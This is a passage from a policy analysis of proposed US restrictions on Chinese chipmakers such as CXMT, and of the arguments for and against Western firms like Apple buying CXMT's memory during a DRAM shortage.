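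A separate part of the bill would restrict nearly everything with American content or technology that goes to Chinese-owned factories making advanced-node chips. The same restrictions would apply to every site in China belonging to CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Hua Hong (another large foundry), Huawei or any Chinese toolmaker, whatever the site makes. For CXMT, this would have most of the effect of being put on the Commerce Department's list. It would also be harder to give up in negotiations, because the department can remove a company from its list but can't repeal a statute.

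One clause, which could reach much further than its drafters probably intended, extends the factory restrictions to any company with a joint venture, a "technology transfer or collaboration agreement" or a similar arrangement with a named company. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license YMTC's patents. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories from the countrywide controls, but its definition of a restricted factory does not include that exemption. Read literally, the bill might therefore restrict Samsung's Xi'an plant because of a patent licence. The Korean companies have a large stake in whether the clause survived the negotiations.

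#### Allied governments and servicing

The April bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If the defence bill kept those terms and the president signed it on 31 December, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The Commerce Department would then claim jurisdiction over tools from any country that had not complied. It could do so if a machine contained any American content, or even a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip.

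The largest immediate change would be to servicing. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. The bill counts installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice as servicing, and would have officials refuse licences for all of them at restricted factories.

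FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, predicts that ending this work could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and live in China, so the factories could hire them at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. The machines' lasers regularly need new components, which mostly come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, although the Chinese company RSLaser might supply substitutes. China can replace many etching and deposition tools, but not ASML's best machines.

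If ChinaTalk is right about the engineers, the damage would be gradual and concentrated in lithography, but it would still affect Western memory buyers. CXMT reportedly wants to add 300,000 wafers a month, about 16% of what it and the three leaders process now. Without the machines for that expansion, high DRAM prices would ease less than expected. The Act's supporters seldom count this as a drawback, perhaps because most of the missing chips would have gone into Chinese phones, but Chinese phone makers would then bid for Samsung's chips instead.

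The Dutch and Japanese governments could also resist. In 1982 President Reagan ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the subsidiaries to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that this case is different because Washington has been negotiating with the allies for years and the Netherlands and Japan already accept some American jurisdiction over chip tools. But both countries have let their companies keep servicing the machines, a fairly clear sign that they would prefer the servicing to continue.

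### Allowing purchases only for products sold in China

Apple needs no permission to use CXMT's memory in devices for the Chinese market, so the US government could either promise not to punish such purchases or impose a ban that exempts them.

A written condition would partly answer the senators' objection that Apple could extend the chips to phones sold in other countries with a single decision. Doing so would break a rule, and a laboratory could detect the breach by opening an iPhone bought outside China. The condition would also weaken Beijing's leverage, because cutting off the chips would reduce the supply of phones that Chinese workers assemble and Chinese customers want.

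But the condition would not address CXMT's income, and it would be stricter than PC makers' current practice. HP would have to remove the chips from laptops sold in Europe and the rest of Asia.

ChinaTalk's essay on buying from CXMT is inconsistent about purchases for the Chinese market. It first recommends them, but later ranks them below wider access that Washington could withdraw or limit with tariffs and quotas. The later ranking fits the essay's main argument better, because a buyer gains little bargaining power over Samsung from a supplier it can use in only one country.

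### Would cheap memory create dependence?

The seven senators who wrote to Apple compared memory with steel, batteries and shipbuilding. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, they argued that subsidised Chinese capacity pushed prices below market levels in those industries, drove out Western producers and left buyers dependent. By the same argument, China would first drive out rival memory makers and then use its position as leverage. The senators also noted that state-owned shareholders held over 35% of CXMT before its stock market listing.

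#### Driving out rivals

The history of the memory industry makes the first step believable. Akhter writes that ten companies had about 80% of the DRAM market in 1995, and that repeated price crashes have since left only three large makers outside China. But those crashes happened without CXMT, which was founded only in 2016. They show that a glut can destroy a memory maker and that governments often fail to save one. Japan, for example, put ¥30 billion into Elpida, which collapsed less than three years later.

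CXMT may no longer need the state to survive a long downturn, even though it reportedly spends 20% to 30% more per bit than the leaders. If prices fell to the leaders' production costs, CXMT at its third-quarter output would sell about 40 billion yuan of memory a year that cost 50 billion to make. With another 15 billion spent on research, it would lose 25 billion a year. Its 285 billion yuan of cash would cover that loss for over 11 years if it stopped expanding. This makes CXMT a tougher competitor than its record of losses suggests.

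Its rivals have become richer too. Micron, the smallest of the three, had about $40 billion of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so a quick collapse is unlikely. But Micron has also committed about $200 billion to production in the United States, and a crash while it was still building would hurt. Micron would more likely build less than planned, which would leave Western buyers short of DRAM in the next boom.

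ChinaTalk expects near-term expansions by the three leading makers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron), such as Samsung's P4 and P5 factories, to make HBM, while CXMT's new Shanghai factory makes mostly ordinary DRAM. If CXMT doubled its capacity and the leaders' stayed the same, CXMT would process about a third of the four companies' wafers for ordinary DRAM. Its share measured in bits would be lower, because each of its wafers holds fewer bits. Large factories from SK Hynix in Yongin and Micron in Boise should reduce CXMT's share again around 2028, and the leaders can convert HBM lines to ordinary memory if prices justify it.

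CXMT's technical lag protects the expensive end of the market more than the cheap end. ChinaTalk argues that Apple would not put worse memory in a new iPhone to save money, so memory is a race to the next process generation, which China will lose under export controls. But a school laptop does not need the newest memory. CXMT could also close part of the gap without EUV machines, as Micron did for two generations.

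#### Gaining leverage

China could do less harm by withholding DRAM than by withholding Nexperia's parts, although Nexperia's case showed that a supplier can cause harm without a monopoly. If Beijing stopped CXMT's exports, the company would sell those chips in China. Chinese phone makers would then need less Korean memory, and Samsung could sell what they no longer bought to HP. The world would have as much memory as before, though foreign buyers would face some months of disruption while they qualified replacements and rearranged contracts.

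This works only while China uses more DRAM than it makes. It clearly does now, since most Chinese-brand Android phones apparently still contain foreign memory. If CXMT's output ever exceeded Chinese demand, a halt in exports would remove chips from the market altogether, which would give China serious leverage. The ratio of China's DRAM output to its consumption is therefore a better warning sign than CXMT's share of the world market.

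In Akhter's examples, Beijing's power over Apple does not come from memory chips either. Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-owned operator in 2018, and in 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese store on the day regulators ordered it to. Beijing could make these demands because Apple sells and assembles so many phones in China. Refusing CXMT's chips would keep Apple's dependence on China from growing in one more way, but would remove very little of it.

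### The case for exclusion and the case for limited purchases

Akhter's best argument is that Western companies would lose little by excluding CXMT now, because its factories are full. If they wait until a glut, CXMT will have memory to spare, a reputation gained through Apple and customers who would fight a ban. A government that ever means to exclude CXMT should do it before Western companies depend on its chips. Akhter would combine exclusion with subsidies, faster permits and long-term purchase commitments for new allied factories. These measures would take years to help, so exclusion would do nothing for buyers during the present shortage.

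ChinaTalk draws the opposite conclusion from CXMT's full factories. If Western buyers can get only a little of CXMT's memory, they can't become very dependent on it or help the company much, but having CXMT as a qualified supplier might still restrain the big three's prices. Washington could permit purchases during the shortage and stop them later, which might leave CXMT with factories built for customers it had lost. ChinaTalk admits that CXMT is too clever to fall for this easily. A larger problem is that Washington might not be able to stop the purchases, since buyers who had paid to qualify CXMT's memory would lobby to keep buying it.

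ChinaTalk seems closer to the truth for 2026, because the harm from small purchases of standard chips is hard to find. Akhter's case will become stronger when CXMT has spare capacity. A time limit on any permission would partly address both arguments, especially if the terms also barred advance payments and technical help.

Device makers mostly want more memory and rules they can plan around. Apple's argument about leverage is weaker than its argument about supply, but it would gain from almost any written rule that settled what it may buy. Micron would benefit from excluding CXMT and has lobbied for it, though it still earns about 9% of its revenue in mainland China and could lose more of that revenue if Beijing retaliated. South Korea also has divided interests because Samsung and SK Hynix compete with CXMT but make much of their own memory in Chinese factories that need American tools.

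*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's response to the chip measures in the defence bill. Akhter argues that fear of retaliation should not stop a listing, since American restraint does not prevent Chinese escalation, and gives China's 2023 restrictions on Micron as an example. But those came seven months after the sweeping US controls of October 2022, so they are better evidence that restrictions provoke a response. China could retaliate without stopping memory exports, by restricting Micron further or withholding critical minerals, which Western companies would find much harder to replace than CXMT's DRAM.
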